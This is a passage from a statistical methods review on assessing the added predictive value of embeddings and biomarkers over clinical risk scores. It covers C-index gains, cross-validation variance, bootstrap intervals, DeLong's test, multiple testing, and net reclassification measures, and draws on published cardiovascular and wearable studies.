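Finally, a statistically significant gain may be too small to be useful, since almost any contribution becomes significant in a large enough cohort. Boulesteix and Sauerbrei cite work on yes-or-no outcomes in which even a marker with an odds ratio of 3 did not classify patients well. The likelihood-ratio test is best for deciding whether an embedding adds any predictive value, and ΔC on held-out people is best for describing how much it adds.

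### Heart motion on MRI

The cardiac motion study used most of these safeguards. Its researchers took MRI scans from 72,386 UK Biobank participants without cardiovascular disease, of whom 367 later developed heart failure. A network compressed the shape and movement of the heart's two main chambers over a full beat into 64 numbers. The researchers then subtracted the values expected for a person's age, sex and body surface area, and divided by the expected spread:

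ẑ = (z − μ(age, sex, size)) / σ(age, sex, size)

An embedding treated this way should contain little of the age and sex information already in a clinical score. A penalised Cox model combined the 64 adjusted numbers into one latent motion score.

The clinical comparator was PCP-HF, a score for heart failure that uses the familiar risk factors plus BMI, blood glucose and an electrocardiogram measurement. The researchers refitted it to their own data. They also built a rival imaging score from seven conventional MRI measurements, including how much blood each chamber pumps out and how thick the heart wall is, using the same kind of Cox model. They split the cohort in half at random, balancing the heart failure cases, and did all the fitting in one half. The other half, with about 184 cases, supplied the results:

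| Predictors | C-index | Predicted cases per observed case, 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| PCP-HF, published coefficients | 0.685 | – |
| PCP-HF, refitted | 0.704 | 1.23 |
| Refitted PCP-HF and conventional MRI score | 0.764 | 1.21 |
| Refitted PCP-HF and latent motion score | 0.785 | 1.16 |
| Refitted PCP-HF and both MRI scores | 0.784 | 1.16 |

The abstract highlights the rise from 0.704 to 0.785, a gain of 0.081. The paper also reports a paired-bootstrap interval of 0.0056 to 0.0371 (p = 0.008), but that interval is for a different comparison, between the model containing the latent score and the model containing the conventional MRI score. The C-indices of these two models differ by 0.021, which lies inside the interval, while 0.081 is far outside it.

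The seven conventional measurements raised the C-index by 0.060, about three-quarters of the headline gain over PCP-HF. Most of that gain therefore comes from using an MRI scan to predict heart failure, and about 0.02 is specific to the learned representation. The conventional measurements added nothing once the latent score was in the model, which suggests that the embedding had captured their predictive information.

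PCP-HF may also have performed worse here than it would in a clinic. The imaging visit included no blood tests, so the researchers used cholesterol and glucose values from an earlier visit and filled in missing ones statistically. Measurements from the imaging visit might have narrowed the gap between PCP-HF and the two imaging models, but would probably have affected both imaging models alike.

The way the researchers combined the scores may have made the embedding look less useful than it is. Their Cox model for the latent score fitted a curve with three coefficients to each of the 64 numbers, which makes 192 coefficients for about 184 cases. If they then estimated the weight of the finished score in the same half of the cohort, without out-of-fold predictions, they probably gave it too much weight, which would lower the C-index in the other half.

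It is less certain that the heart's motion itself improves prediction. Using only the two frames in which the heart is fullest and emptiest lowered the C-index by 0.014, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.0001 to 0.0273). The latent score predicted cardiovascular death and death from any cause about as well as the conventional score.

### Health age from a wearable

Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) tested Coachable Health Age, a much simpler measure than an embedding. It uses hazard ratios (the factors by which event rates differ) from earlier studies to convert resting heart rate, daily steps, sleep duration and active minutes into years added to or subtracted from a person's age. The formula does not depend on outcomes in the test cohort, so adding the measure to the Cox model as a single predictor avoids the problem of fitting a score and adding it to the model on the same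 data.

The test used 14,663 people in All of Us, a large US research cohort, who had worn Fitbits and had none of the diseases under study. During follow-up, 1,402 of them received a first diagnosis of hypertension, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease. Lee and colleagues compared a Cox model on age, sex and BMI with one that also included the difference between health age and actual age:

| Group | Age, sex and BMI | With health age added | ΔC |
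|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6485 | 0.6541 | 0.0056 |
| Under 50 (549 events) | 0.6648 | 0.6762 | 0.0114 |

Five-fold cross-validation gave almost the same overall gain, 0.0053, as expected when the larger model has only one extra coefficient and 1,402 events to estimate it. If the model added hundreds of embedding entries instead, the two figures could differ greatly.

The study also illustrates the difference in sensitivity between the tests. The p-value was 0.005 for ΔC and 0.0003 for the health-age coefficient in the Cox model. In a sample this large, a test of one coefficient gives nearly the same result as the likelihood-ratio test. The evidence for an effect is strong, but the effect is small, with each additional year of health age multiplying the event rate by only 1.02.

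Lee and colleagues planned the comparison within age groups because age separates people so well across a wide age range. The gain was largest in adults under 50, at about twice the overall figure. A measure of daily habits may be more informative when the people it ranks are closer in age.

However, the baseline model is a weak comparator for this outcome because it did not include blood pressure, and 1,125 of the 1,402 people with a new diagnosis had hypertension. The result shows that the wearable data add a little to age, sex and BMI, but much of that gain might disappear if the baseline included a single blood pressure reading.

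### Separating new predictors from refitting

A combined model can improve on a published score because it has new predictors or because its weights suit the new cohort better. Underwood, Reeve and colleagues (2026), in *Upgrading survival models with CARE*, provide a way to tell these apart. Their method, CARE, fits a new model g to the study's data and blends it with the existing score:

f = θs + (1 − θ)g

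The weight θ ranges from 0, where the blend leaves out the published score, to 1, where the blend is the published score. Cross-validation determines θ and the penalty for g together, using the partial likelihood in people whose data were not used to fit g. The method requires only the score's predictions for the new participants, not its original data.

This differs from an offset, where the score always keeps its full weight. With few new participants, g is unreliable and the published score gets most of the weight in the blend. As the number of participants grows, the weight shifts to the new model. Underwood and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the blend's error shrinks at least as fast as the error of its better component.

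They applied CARE to SCORE2, the European cardiovascular score, using UK Biobank data from 162,682 women and 121,333 men. One-third of each group served as the test set. The new model allowed curved effects and interactions, and they ran it with three sets of predictors:

| Predictors in the new model | Improvement in C-index, women | Improvement in C-index, men |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE2's own inputs | 0.51% | 0.44% |
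| Also neighbourhood deprivation | 0.73% | 0.69% |
| Also deprivation and two polygenic scores | 1.52% | 2.26% |

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The two used here were for coronary artery disease and ischaemic stroke.

The gain of about 0.7% is for the model that includes neighbourhood deprivation, but most of it did not come from adding deprivation. Refitting SCORE2's own inputs in a more flexible model had already produced gains of 0.51% in women and 0.44% in men, which leaves roughly 0.2 percentage points for deprivation. If Underwood and colleagues had compared only the final model with the published score, deprivation's contribution would have appeared about three times as large as it was.

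The polygenic scores contributed more. With all three new predictors in the model, the polygenic scores and deprivation together accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement in women and four-fifths in men. The flexible model mattered less. An ordinary Cox model with the same predictors, blended with SCORE2 in the same way, improved the C-index by 1.56% in women and 2.00% in men.

These percentages are small in absolute terms. With a C-index of around 0.7, a 0.7% improvement adds about 0.005 if it is relative, or 0.007 if it means percentage points. Both are close to the 0.004 to 0.005 that PREVENT gained from its three optional inputs, one of which is also neighbourhood deprivation.

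## How much of a difference is sampling noise

A gain of 0.005 in C-index, like the ones in the SCORE2 study, could appear or disappear if researchers recruited different people. Three things can change a measured ΔC when a team repeats a study:

- The test patients. By chance, a sample may contain more people whom the embedding ranks well.
- The training patients. Different people give the Cox model different coefficients.
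- Random choices in the computation, such as a neural network's starting weights or the split into folds. Programmers control these with a number called a seed.

A hospital that buys a finished model with fixed coefficients only needs to know how much the result depends on the test patients. A claim that sleep embeddings in general predict better than PREVENT must also account for variation from training, because another team would fit its own coefficients. Nadeau and Bengio point out in *Inference for the Generalization Error* that most significance tests in machine-learning papers ignore this variation. Random seeds matter most for fine-tuned networks. A ridge-penalised Cox model on a frozen embedding has a single best set of coefficients, so the split into folds is usually the only random choice.

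### The standard error of one C-index

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that an unlimited number of test patients would give. Hanley and McNeil's approximation for an AUC of A, with n₁ people who have the event and n₀ who don't, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). In most cohorts, people without the event far outnumber those with it, and the formula reduces to

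SE ≈ √[(Q₂ − A²) / n₁]

For A = 0.75, Q₂ − A² is 0.080. The standard error is therefore about 0.028 with 100 events, which gives a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.81. With 1,000 events it is about 0.009, and the interval runs from 0.73 to 0.77. Recruiting more people who stay healthy hardly reduces the standard error. With 100 events, it is 0.029 in a cohort of 1,000 and 0.028 in a cohort of 100,000.

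The formula treats the outcome as yes or no and ignores censoring, so it is only approximate for Harrell's C. It is still useful for judging papers that report the number of events but no confidence interval.

### Why a paired difference is more precise

These intervals are much wider than most of the gains in this field. But when two models rank the same people, their errors partly cancel. A sample with many hard-to-rank pairs lowers both C-indices, and the difference between them changes less. If r is the correlation between the two estimates across repeated samples,

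SE(ΔC) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

For two models with a C-index near 0.75:

| Correlation r | SE of ΔC, 100 events | SE of ΔC, 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different patients) | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Published results suggest that r is often above 0.9. In the cardiac MRI study, the interval for the latent motion score's gain over conventional measurements ran from 0.0056 to 0.0371, which implies a standard error of about 0.008. The standard error of a single C-index with 184 cases would be about 0.020, so r must have been around 0.92. Lee and colleagues reported a gain of 0.0056 (p = 0.005) from adding health age to age, sex and BMI. That implies a standard error of 0.002 and an r of about 0.97, which is expected when the larger model has only one extra predictor. An embedding and a score that share no inputs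 would probably have a lower r.

Even paired comparisons need many events. A study with r = 0.9 needs about 1,260 events to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.005 takes four times as many.

### Why the folds are not independent

Five-fold cross-validation gives five values of ΔC, but they are not independent. Any two of the five training sets have three-quarters of their members in common, and the people used to test one model are also used to train the other four. The naive standard error of the average, s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the five values, ignores this overlap and is usually too small.

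Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, work out the consequences for measures that average an error over people. With n people in folds of m, the variance of the cross-validated average is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

Here σ² is the variance of one person's error, ω is the covariance between the errors of two people in the same fold, whose predictions come from the same model, and γ is the covariance for two people in different folds. Even small covariances can matter because their terms don't shrink as n grows, while the σ² term does. With 1,000 people, five folds and σ² = 1, raising ω and γ from 0 to 0.001 doubles the variance of the cross-validated estimate.

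No formula can give an unbiased estimate of this variance from a single run of cross-validation for every data distribution. An unbiased estimate would have to combine products of the errors, and the expected value of each product includes the square of the unknown average error. That square cancels only if the weights on the three terms add up to zero, but the weights in the variance formula are 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1.

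Bengio and Grandvalet show that the same result holds for paired differences between two models. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits does not solve the problem, because it reuses the same people. The theorem does not strictly cover the C-index, because the C-index depends on pairs of people, but the cross-validation folds share data in the same way.

#### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

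A common remedy is to enlarge the standard error according to the relative size of the test and training sets. The formula, as implemented in digimatchem's *corrected_resampled_ttest*, a software function, is

SE² = (1/K + n_test/n_train) × s²

With five folds, the test set is a quarter the size of the training set, so the bracket is 1/5 + 1/4 = 0.45 instead of 0.20. The standard error grows by a factor of √(0.45/0.20) = 1.5.

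Suppose the embedding's gains in five folds are 0.004, 0.009, 0.001, 0.012 and 0.006. Their average is 0.0064, and their standard deviation, s, is 0.0043. The naive standard error is 0.0019, and a t-test gives p = 0.03. After the correction, the standard error is 0.0029 and p = 0.09.

The correction is a rule of thumb that Nadeau and Bengio developed for repeated random splits. It assumes a value for the correlation between the results instead of estimating it from the data.

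#### Nested cross-validation for intervals

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, estimate the error of cross-validation directly. They call their method nested cross-validation, although it serves a different purpose from the procedure of the same name for choosing a penalty. Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation*, adapt it to the C-index:

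1. Set one fold aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining folds to get an estimate of C.
3. Fit the model to all the remaining folds and calculate its C in the fold set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two values.
5. Subtract the sampling variance of the C from step 3.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random splits, then average.

The difference in step 4 contains the error of the cross-validation estimate and the sampling error of the held-out fold. Subtracting the fold's sampling error leaves the mean squared error of the cross-validation estimate. The square root of this mean squared error, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the naive standard error.

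Sun and Tibshirani tested 90% intervals, which should miss the true value 10% of the time:

| Data | Naive SE | Nested SE | Naive intervals that missed | Nested intervals that missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer trial, 11 predictors | 0.026 | 0.036 | 17% | 10% |
| Cancer gene expression, 150 patients, 180 genes | 0.035 | 0.065 | 21% | 11% |
| Simulation, 100 people, 150 predictors | 0.027 | 0.063 | 36% | 13% |
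| Simulation (exponential survival times), 1,000 people, 10 predictors | 0.009 | 0.014 | 14% | 9% |

The naive standard error was too small by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3, and it was least accurate when there were more predictors than people. Bates and colleagues found a factor of 1.6 in a simulation with 90 people and 1,000 predictors. Multiplying the naive standard error by 1.5 is therefore reasonable for many studies, but it is too small a correction for an embedding with hundreds of entries in a small cohort. Coverage was generally better in larger samples.

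The method is slow because ten folds and 200 random splits require about 20,000 model fits, so *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (*Fast Computation*, 2026) looks for faster ways to compute it. Sun and Tibshirani also tested the method only for the C-index of a single model. Researchers could apply the same steps to ΔC, but they would need to check whether the coverage is the same.

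Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average performance of models fitted to many training sets better than it estimates the performance of the one model a team will use. A cross-validated C-index therefore measures the performance of the modelling method more than that of the final model.

### Averaging over folds or pooling predictions

With cross-validation, researchers can calculate the C-index in each fold and average the results, or they can pool all the out-of-fold predictions and calculate it once.

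With five folds, about 80% of the pairs that pooling compares have predictions from two different models. The models may put their predictions on slightly different scales, for example because each uses a different penalty, and then a person can rank higher just because of the fold they are in. Suppose every model has a C-index of 0.75 within its own fold, but each fold's predictions shift up or down at random by half of the standard deviation among people with the same outcome. Under the normal model used earlier, the pooled C-index falls to about 0.73. This loss can differ between an embedding and a score, because a published score uses the same equation in every fold and its C-index does not fall for this reason.

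Averaging avoids this problem and loses little precision when there are many events. With 100 events split across five folds, each fold's C-index is based on about 20 events and has a standard error of 0.063, but the average of the five is nearly as precise as a single C-index based on all 100. Averaging works badly for very rare outcomes, because the C-index is erratic in a fold with one or two events and undefined in a fold with none. In that case, researchers can convert the predictions to ranks within each fold before pooling them, or use fewer folds.

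### Reading HealthFormer's intervals

The HealthFormer paper gives a "95% CI" for every C-index. Lutsker and colleagues calculated it as the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation across the five folds. For death from any cause, the embedding's C-index had a standard deviation of 0.0021, so the interval runs from 0.7804 to 0.7886.

This formula describes where the C-index of a single fold would tend to fall, whereas a confidence interval should describe the uncertainty of the average. The width is still about right. The Nadeau–Bengio correction gives a standard error of √0.45 = 0.67 standard deviations, and with only five values the multiplier should be 2.78 instead of 1.96. The result is 1.86 standard deviations on each side, close to the published 1.96. However, a standard deviation based on five values is very uncertain, and the true one could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times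 as large.

For rheumatoid arthritis, only one fold worked, so the paper lists a standard deviation of zero and an interval from 0.6820 to 0.6820. This makes the least reliable of the 30 estimates look the most precise.

The intervals also describe each model separately, not the difference between two models. A difference is probably real if the two intervals don't overlap, but it may be real even if they do, because a paired comparison is more precise. By this rough test, the embedding clearly beat age, sex and BMI for 22 of the 27 outcomes on which it had the higher C-index, leaving aside rheumatoid arthritis.

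The embedding has a higher C-index than the raw measurements, with intervals that don't overlap, only for death from any cause, from cancer and from cardiovascular disease. For death from neurodegenerative disease, the embedding led by 0.020, but the intervals overlap. The raw-measurement model's C-index varied between folds with a standard deviation of 0.016, so most of that lead could be noise. Reporting the differences within each fold would settle many of these cases without new experiments.

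### CARDINAL's spread comes from training alone

The figure after a plus-or-minus sign can also measure how much a result varies with the data used to train the model. In *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT*, Gabriel, Kittisut and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of each prediction model on different parts of their training data and tested all five on the same held-out patients. They report a C-index of 0.753 ± 0.015 for their embedding of heart scans and 0.622 ± 0.000 for PREVENT-ASCVD.

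PREVENT's spread is zero because its published equation ranks the patients identically every time, but its C-index is still uncertain. The test set is a fifth of a cohort with 561 events in ten years, so it should contain about 112 events. By the Hanley–McNeil approximation, the choice of test patients alone gives both C-indices a standard error of nearly 0.03. The difference of 0.131 is too large for this sampling noise to explain, but smaller differences in the paper may not be.

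For ten-year events, the embedding had an AUC of 0.866 ± 0.020 across five models, and radiomics, a set of 70 shape measurements from the same scans, had 0.826 ± 0.023. Gabriel and colleagues tested the difference using individual patients and found p = 0.249. Treating the five models as independent experiments would instead give a standard error of 0.014 for the difference, putting it nearly three standard errors from zero. Only about 170 test patients had enough follow-up for this analysis, and the spread across models does not measure how much the result depends on those patients.

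### The smallest p-value five folds can give

Researchers often compare fold results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which looks at the signs and ranks of the differences. If the two models are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns for five folds. The most extreme patterns are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

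2/32 = 0.0625

No gain, however large, can reach p < 0.05 with five folds. Gabriel and colleagues compared the C-indices of their embedding and radiomics and got p = 0.0625, which they acknowledge is the minimum possible. This result means only that the embedding had the higher C-index in all five folds.

Repeating five-fold cross-validation ten times would produce 50 differences and could give a p-value below one in a trillion without adding any patients. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but these would all come from the same patients, split into folds differently each time.

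### The paired bootstrap

A better approach is to treat the patient as the unit of analysis. The paired bootstrap imitates the recruitment of new test patients by resampling the ones in the study. For two models with fixed coefficients and a separate test set of n people:

1. Calculate the C-index of both models and their difference, ΔC.
2. Draw n people at random from the test set with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep each person's follow-up, outcome and both predictions together.
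3. Calculate ΔC in the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 2,000 differences as a 95% interval.

The bootstrap is paired because each resampled person keeps both models' predictions. Resampling separately for each model would ignore the correlation between those predictions and give an interval several times too wide. The method works for Harrell's C, Uno's C, the time-dependent AUC or any other measure, as long as step 3 recalculates everything that depends on the sample, including Uno's censoring weights.

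This version accounts only for variation from sampling test patients. It suits a finished model, and is a reasonable shortcut for out-of-fold predictions in a very large cohort, where different training patients would barely change the coefficients. For out-of-fold predictions, researchers should resample patients within each fold and average the C-indices as before.

In a smaller study, or when the claim is about a method, researchers should repeat the model fitting inside the bootstrap. Each round draws a new sample from the whole cohort and reruns the entire cross-validation, including PCA, the choice of penalty and both Cox models. All copies of a person must go into the same fold to prevent leakage. A bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original people, so the refitted models tend to perform a little worse. For this reason, it is safer to use the rounds to estimate a standard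 error and centre the interval on the original ΔC.

Even with a frozen embedding, 200 rounds with five folds, two models and 30 outcomes require 60,000 Cox fits. Retraining a fine-tuned network every time usually takes too much compute, but researchers can at least train it with several seeds and report the variation across seeds separately.

### DeLong's test and nested models

For yes-or-no outcomes, DeLong's test gives a similar answer to the simple bootstrap without resampling. For each person with the event, let a be the share of people without it whom the new model ranks lower, minus the same share for the old model. For each person without the event, let b be the share of people with it whom the new model ranks higher, again minus the old model's share. The average of either quantity is the difference in AUC, and

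SE² = var(a)/n₁ + var(b)/n₀

*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains that the test divides the difference by this standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Gabriel and colleagues used it to get the p-value of 0.249.

The test can fail when researchers fit two nested models and compare them on the same data. Suppose the embedding score adds nothing to PREVENT. As the sample grows, its estimated coefficient approaches zero and the two models rank people almost identically. Then a and b shrink towards zero along with the difference, and the ratio no longer follows a normal distribution. Demler and colleagues showed this in 2012. The test then produces far fewer false positives than the nominal 5% and misses many real improvements, according to a summary in *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices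 for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* (2026).

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* defends DeLong's test for nested models when both models are fixed before they are evaluated on independent patients. The added coefficient then no longer depends on the test data, so DeLong's test validly compares those two particular models, though it still ignores variation from training.

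For models fitted and compared on the same data, *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends testing the new predictor's coefficient with a likelihood-ratio or Wald test, without also testing the change in AUC. The coefficient and AUC tests address the same hypothesis, so requiring both to be significant only makes real improvements harder to detect. The endometrial cancer study followed this advice and reported ΔC with an interval only to show the size of the gain. The interval is approximate when the true gain is zero, because Demler and colleagues did not check its coverage in that case.

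### Many outcomes and many models

One embedding can predict dozens of diseases, but each disease tested is another chance for a false positive. If an embedding added nothing for any of 30 outcomes, testing each at the 5% level would still produce 1.5 significant differences on average. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one would be 79%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/30 = 0.0017. This guards against even a single false positive but can miss modest real gains. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Researchers sort the 30 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th with 0.05 × k/30. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones. For example, if the 20th p-value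 is 0.03, it is below its threshold of 0.033, so it and the 19 before it count as significant.

Lutsker and colleagues state that they applied this procedure to the 30 outcomes, but their table of C-indices contains no p-values. Their 27 wins are also weaker evidence than 27 separate experiments would be, because the same patients contribute to several wins. The outcomes include both stroke and ischaemic stroke, and both death from any cause and death from several specific causes.

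Correcting p-values does not change the estimated gains. If all 30 true gains were equal and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.005, the largest estimate would exceed the true gain by about 0.010 on average. An abstract that reports the largest gain will therefore tend to overstate it, and the gain will tend to be smaller in a new cohort.

Comparing many models on one outcome has the same effect, because the best model's score is usually partly due to luck. *Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a study of deaths after hip-fracture surgery, used DeLong's test to compare the best-performing model with each of the others and did not adjust for the number of tests. Naming one main outcome, one embedding model and one comparator before looking at the results removes most of this problem, and researchers can still report the other comparisons as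 exploratory.

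## How large a gain matters

A statistically significant gain in C-index can still be too small to matter, so researchers have to judge its size separately. A marker must be much stronger to add 0.01 to a clinical risk score that already predicts well than to a weak one. Even then, the gain helps patients only if it changes who receives treatment.

### Why the same marker adds less to a strong model

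The normal model used earlier makes the effect easy to calculate. If two predictors are unrelated among people with the same outcome, the squares of their separations add up:

d² = d₁² + d₂²

A marker with an AUC of 0.60 has d₂ = 0.36. Adding it to models of different quality gives these results:

| AUC of the existing model | AUC with the marker added | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
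| 0.60 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.720 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 0.764 | 0.014 |
| 0.80 | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.904 | 0.004 |

The marker is equally informative in every row. A person one standard deviation higher on it has 1.43 times the odds of the event, whatever the existing model predicts. The gain shrinks mainly because the combined separation is the square root of the sum of the two squared separations. A model with an AUC of 0.75 has a separation of 0.95, and adding a marker with a separation of 0.36 raises it only to 1.02. As the AUC approaches 1, it also rises more slowly with separation.

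Khan and colleagues state the same rule in their 2026 criteria. An embedding will therefore usually show a larger gain over age, sex and BMI than over PREVENT, even if it doesn't overlap with either.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the AUC an unrelated marker would need to produce a given gain, which puts gains from different studies on a common scale. Adding health age to age, sex and BMI raised the C-index by 0.0056, from 0.6485. An unrelated marker with an AUC of 0.54 would do the same. PREVENT's three optional inputs added only 0.004 in women, but the C-index was already about 0.794, so the gain corresponds to a better marker, with an AUC of 0.56. The latent motion score's lead of 0.021 over conventional MRI measurements corresponds to an AUC of 0.63. These conversions are rough, because they treat a C-index as an AUC.

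### Proposed cut-offs

The table shows that no single cut-off for ΔC works for every existing model. This marker would meet a minimum of 0.01 when the existing model has an AUC of 0.75 but miss it when the AUC is 0.90.

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined a clinically meaningful threshold for ΔC. As a benchmark, they offer coronary artery calcium, measured by CT scan, which raised the C-index by 0.09 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.13) when added to the pooled cohort equations. This gain makes a poor minimum because it comes from the strongest add-on marker in their comparison, not from an analysis of how much improvement patients need. To raise a model from 0.75 to 0.84, an unrelated marker would need an AUC of 0.77, higher than the model's own.

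Other rules of thumb grade the C-index itself. The 2026 criteria label values from 0.70 to 0.79 "acceptable" in a table and "good" in the text, which suggests that the labels have little basis. The criteria also treat a value of 0.90 or more as a possible sign of overfitting. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject such grading for clinical purposes because no AUC by itself makes a model useful.

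Petroaie, Cosovanu and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action*, explain why a marker with a larger ΔC can be less useful. A marker that barely changes a population's C-index may still change treatment for many people close to the threshold. Another may improve the ranking mostly among people far from the threshold, whose treatment stays the same.

### Relative percentages

Some papers make the size of a gain harder to judge by reporting it as a percentage of the comparator's C-index. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation*, Pham, Cotugno and colleagues (2026) fitted small survival models to the frozen representations of networks pretrained on tables of data. In 58,329 intensive-care patients, their best model predicted death in hospital with a C-index of 0.856, compared with 0.844 for the best model without pretraining,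 a neural network called DeepSurv. The abstract gives this difference of 0.012 as "+1.4%".

The 1.4% is calculated correctly (0.012/0.844), but dividing by the whole C-index has no natural meaning because chance is 0.5, not 0. The same 0.012 is 3.5% of the difference between DeepSurv's C-index and chance, and 7.7% of the difference between its C-index and a perfect 1. A reader who sees only a percentage may also mistake it for percentage points, an ambiguity present in the SCORE2 study.

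Relative percentages also make gains over weak comparators look larger. A rise of 0.012 from an AUC of 0.600 is a 2.0% gain, and a marker unrelated to the comparator could produce it with an AUC of only 0.55. The same rise from 0.844 is a smaller percentage, but such a marker would need an AUC of 0.63 to produce it.

Absolute points avoid these problems. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) reports that a language-model method predicted deaths in intensive care with a C-index of 0.776, compared with 0.746 for SAPS-II, an established score, and gives the gain as 3.0 percentage points. The relative gain would be 4.0%. The choice of comparator still matters, because a Cox model reached 0.753 on the same task and a small neural network 0.770.

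### Net reclassification and integrated discrimination improvement

Frustration with small changes in the AUC led Michael Pencina and colleagues to propose two other measures in 2008. The net reclassification improvement (NRI) counts how often a new model moves people in the right direction:

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

In the categorical version, "up" means moving to a higher risk category, such as from below to above a treatment threshold. The continuous version counts any rise in predicted risk as "up", even from 5.0% to 5.1%. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* explains that the continuous version was meant for diseases without agreed risk categories.

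The integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) measures how much more the new model separates the predicted risks of people with and without the event than the old model does. For each model, researchers subtract the average predicted risk of people without the event from that of people with it. The IDI is the new model's difference minus the old model's.

#### The CALLY study

These measures can look impressive when the AUC has hardly moved. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The CALLY index for risk stratification of advanced cardiovascular-kidney-metabolic syndrome and mortality*, studied an index that combines three blood measurements: albumin, lymphocyte count and C-reactive protein. They added it to age, sex and BMI and tested how well the model identified people who already had advanced heart, kidney and metabolic disease:

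| Cohort | AUC without the index | AUC with the index | NRI | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 11,690 people | 0.894 | 0.895 | 0.197 | 0.0031 |
| Chinese hospital | 0.640 | 0.665 | 0.413 | 0.0247 |

Every NRI and IDI in the table has a p-value below 0.001. Chen and colleagues argue that the AUC is insensitive when the baseline model already performs well, and that the NRI and IDI are more informative about individual patients. They conclude that the index improves risk stratification.

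They do not state which version of the NRI they used, but the survey results look like the continuous one. In the normal model, adding an unrelated marker gives a continuous NRI of

4Φ(d₂/2) − 2

This formula does not include the existing model, so a marker with an AUC of 0.60 has a continuous NRI of 0.28 in every row of the first table, whether it raises the AUC by 0.10 or by 0.004. An NRI of 0.197 corresponds to a marker with an AUC of 0.57, which would raise a model's AUC from 0.894 to about 0.896. The AUC and NRI in the survey are therefore consistent, and both indicate a weak marker. The benchmark NRI of about 0.20 for coronary calcium is categorical, so the similar number does not mean that the CALLY index adds as much predictive value.

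Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TyG × waist circumference composite indicator and cardiovascular disease risk*, found an NRI of 0.222 for an index of blood fat, blood sugar and waist size. That is close to the NRI for CALLY in the survey, although the AUC rose nine times as much as it did with CALLY, from 0.692 to 0.701.

The hospital result is also uncertain in a way that the NRI's p-value (p < 0.001) does not reflect. After adjustment for age, sex and BMI, the CALLY index as a continuous measure was not significantly associated with advanced disease in the hospital patients (p = 0.16), although it was when they were divided into four groups by their index.

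#### The case against these measures

The most serious criticism is that a worse model can have a better NRI. Hilden and Gerds (2014) showed in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* that both measures can favour poorly calibrated models. For example, suppose 500 people have a true risk of 5% and another 500 have a true risk of 15%. The old model predicts both risks correctly. A new model, with no extra information, predicts 4% and 18%.

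Of the 100 people who have the event, 75 are in the high-risk group and move up, while 25 move down, which contributes 0.50 to the continuous NRI. Of the 900 without the event, 475 move down and 425 move up, which contributes 0.06. The NRI is 0.56 and the IDI is 0.011, even though the new model ranks everyone exactly as before and gives everyone the wrong risk. Overfitted models make predictions that are too extreme in the same way.

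Pepe, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, found that the NRI was likely to be positive for a marker with no predictive information, even when they fitted the models in a training set and calculated the NRI in a large, separate test set. The AUC, the Brier score and net benefit do not have this fault, because miscalibration can't produce a large improvement in any of them.

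Significance tests for the NRI are unreliable too. According to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Hilden and Gerds showed that the tests produce false positives far more often than their nominal rate. In *Net Reclassification Indices for Evaluating Risk Prediction Instruments*, Kerr, Wang and colleagues (2013) advise testing the new predictor's coefficient in the regression instead. Researchers who still want an NRI should bootstrap its confidence interval, because the published variance formulas are unsound. Kerr and colleagues prefer the change in net benefit as a single summary of the gain.

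The categorical NRI also combines the effects of new information and recalibration. *Development and validation of two SCORE-based cardiovascular risk prediction models* updates SCORE, the predecessor of SCORE2, for Eastern Europe. In the validation data, recalibrating the old score gave an NRI of 0.09, and adding seven new risk factors to the recalibrated score gave another 0.06. An embedding model fitted to the study's own data can also gain on a published score because it is better calibrated to that data.

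#### The defence

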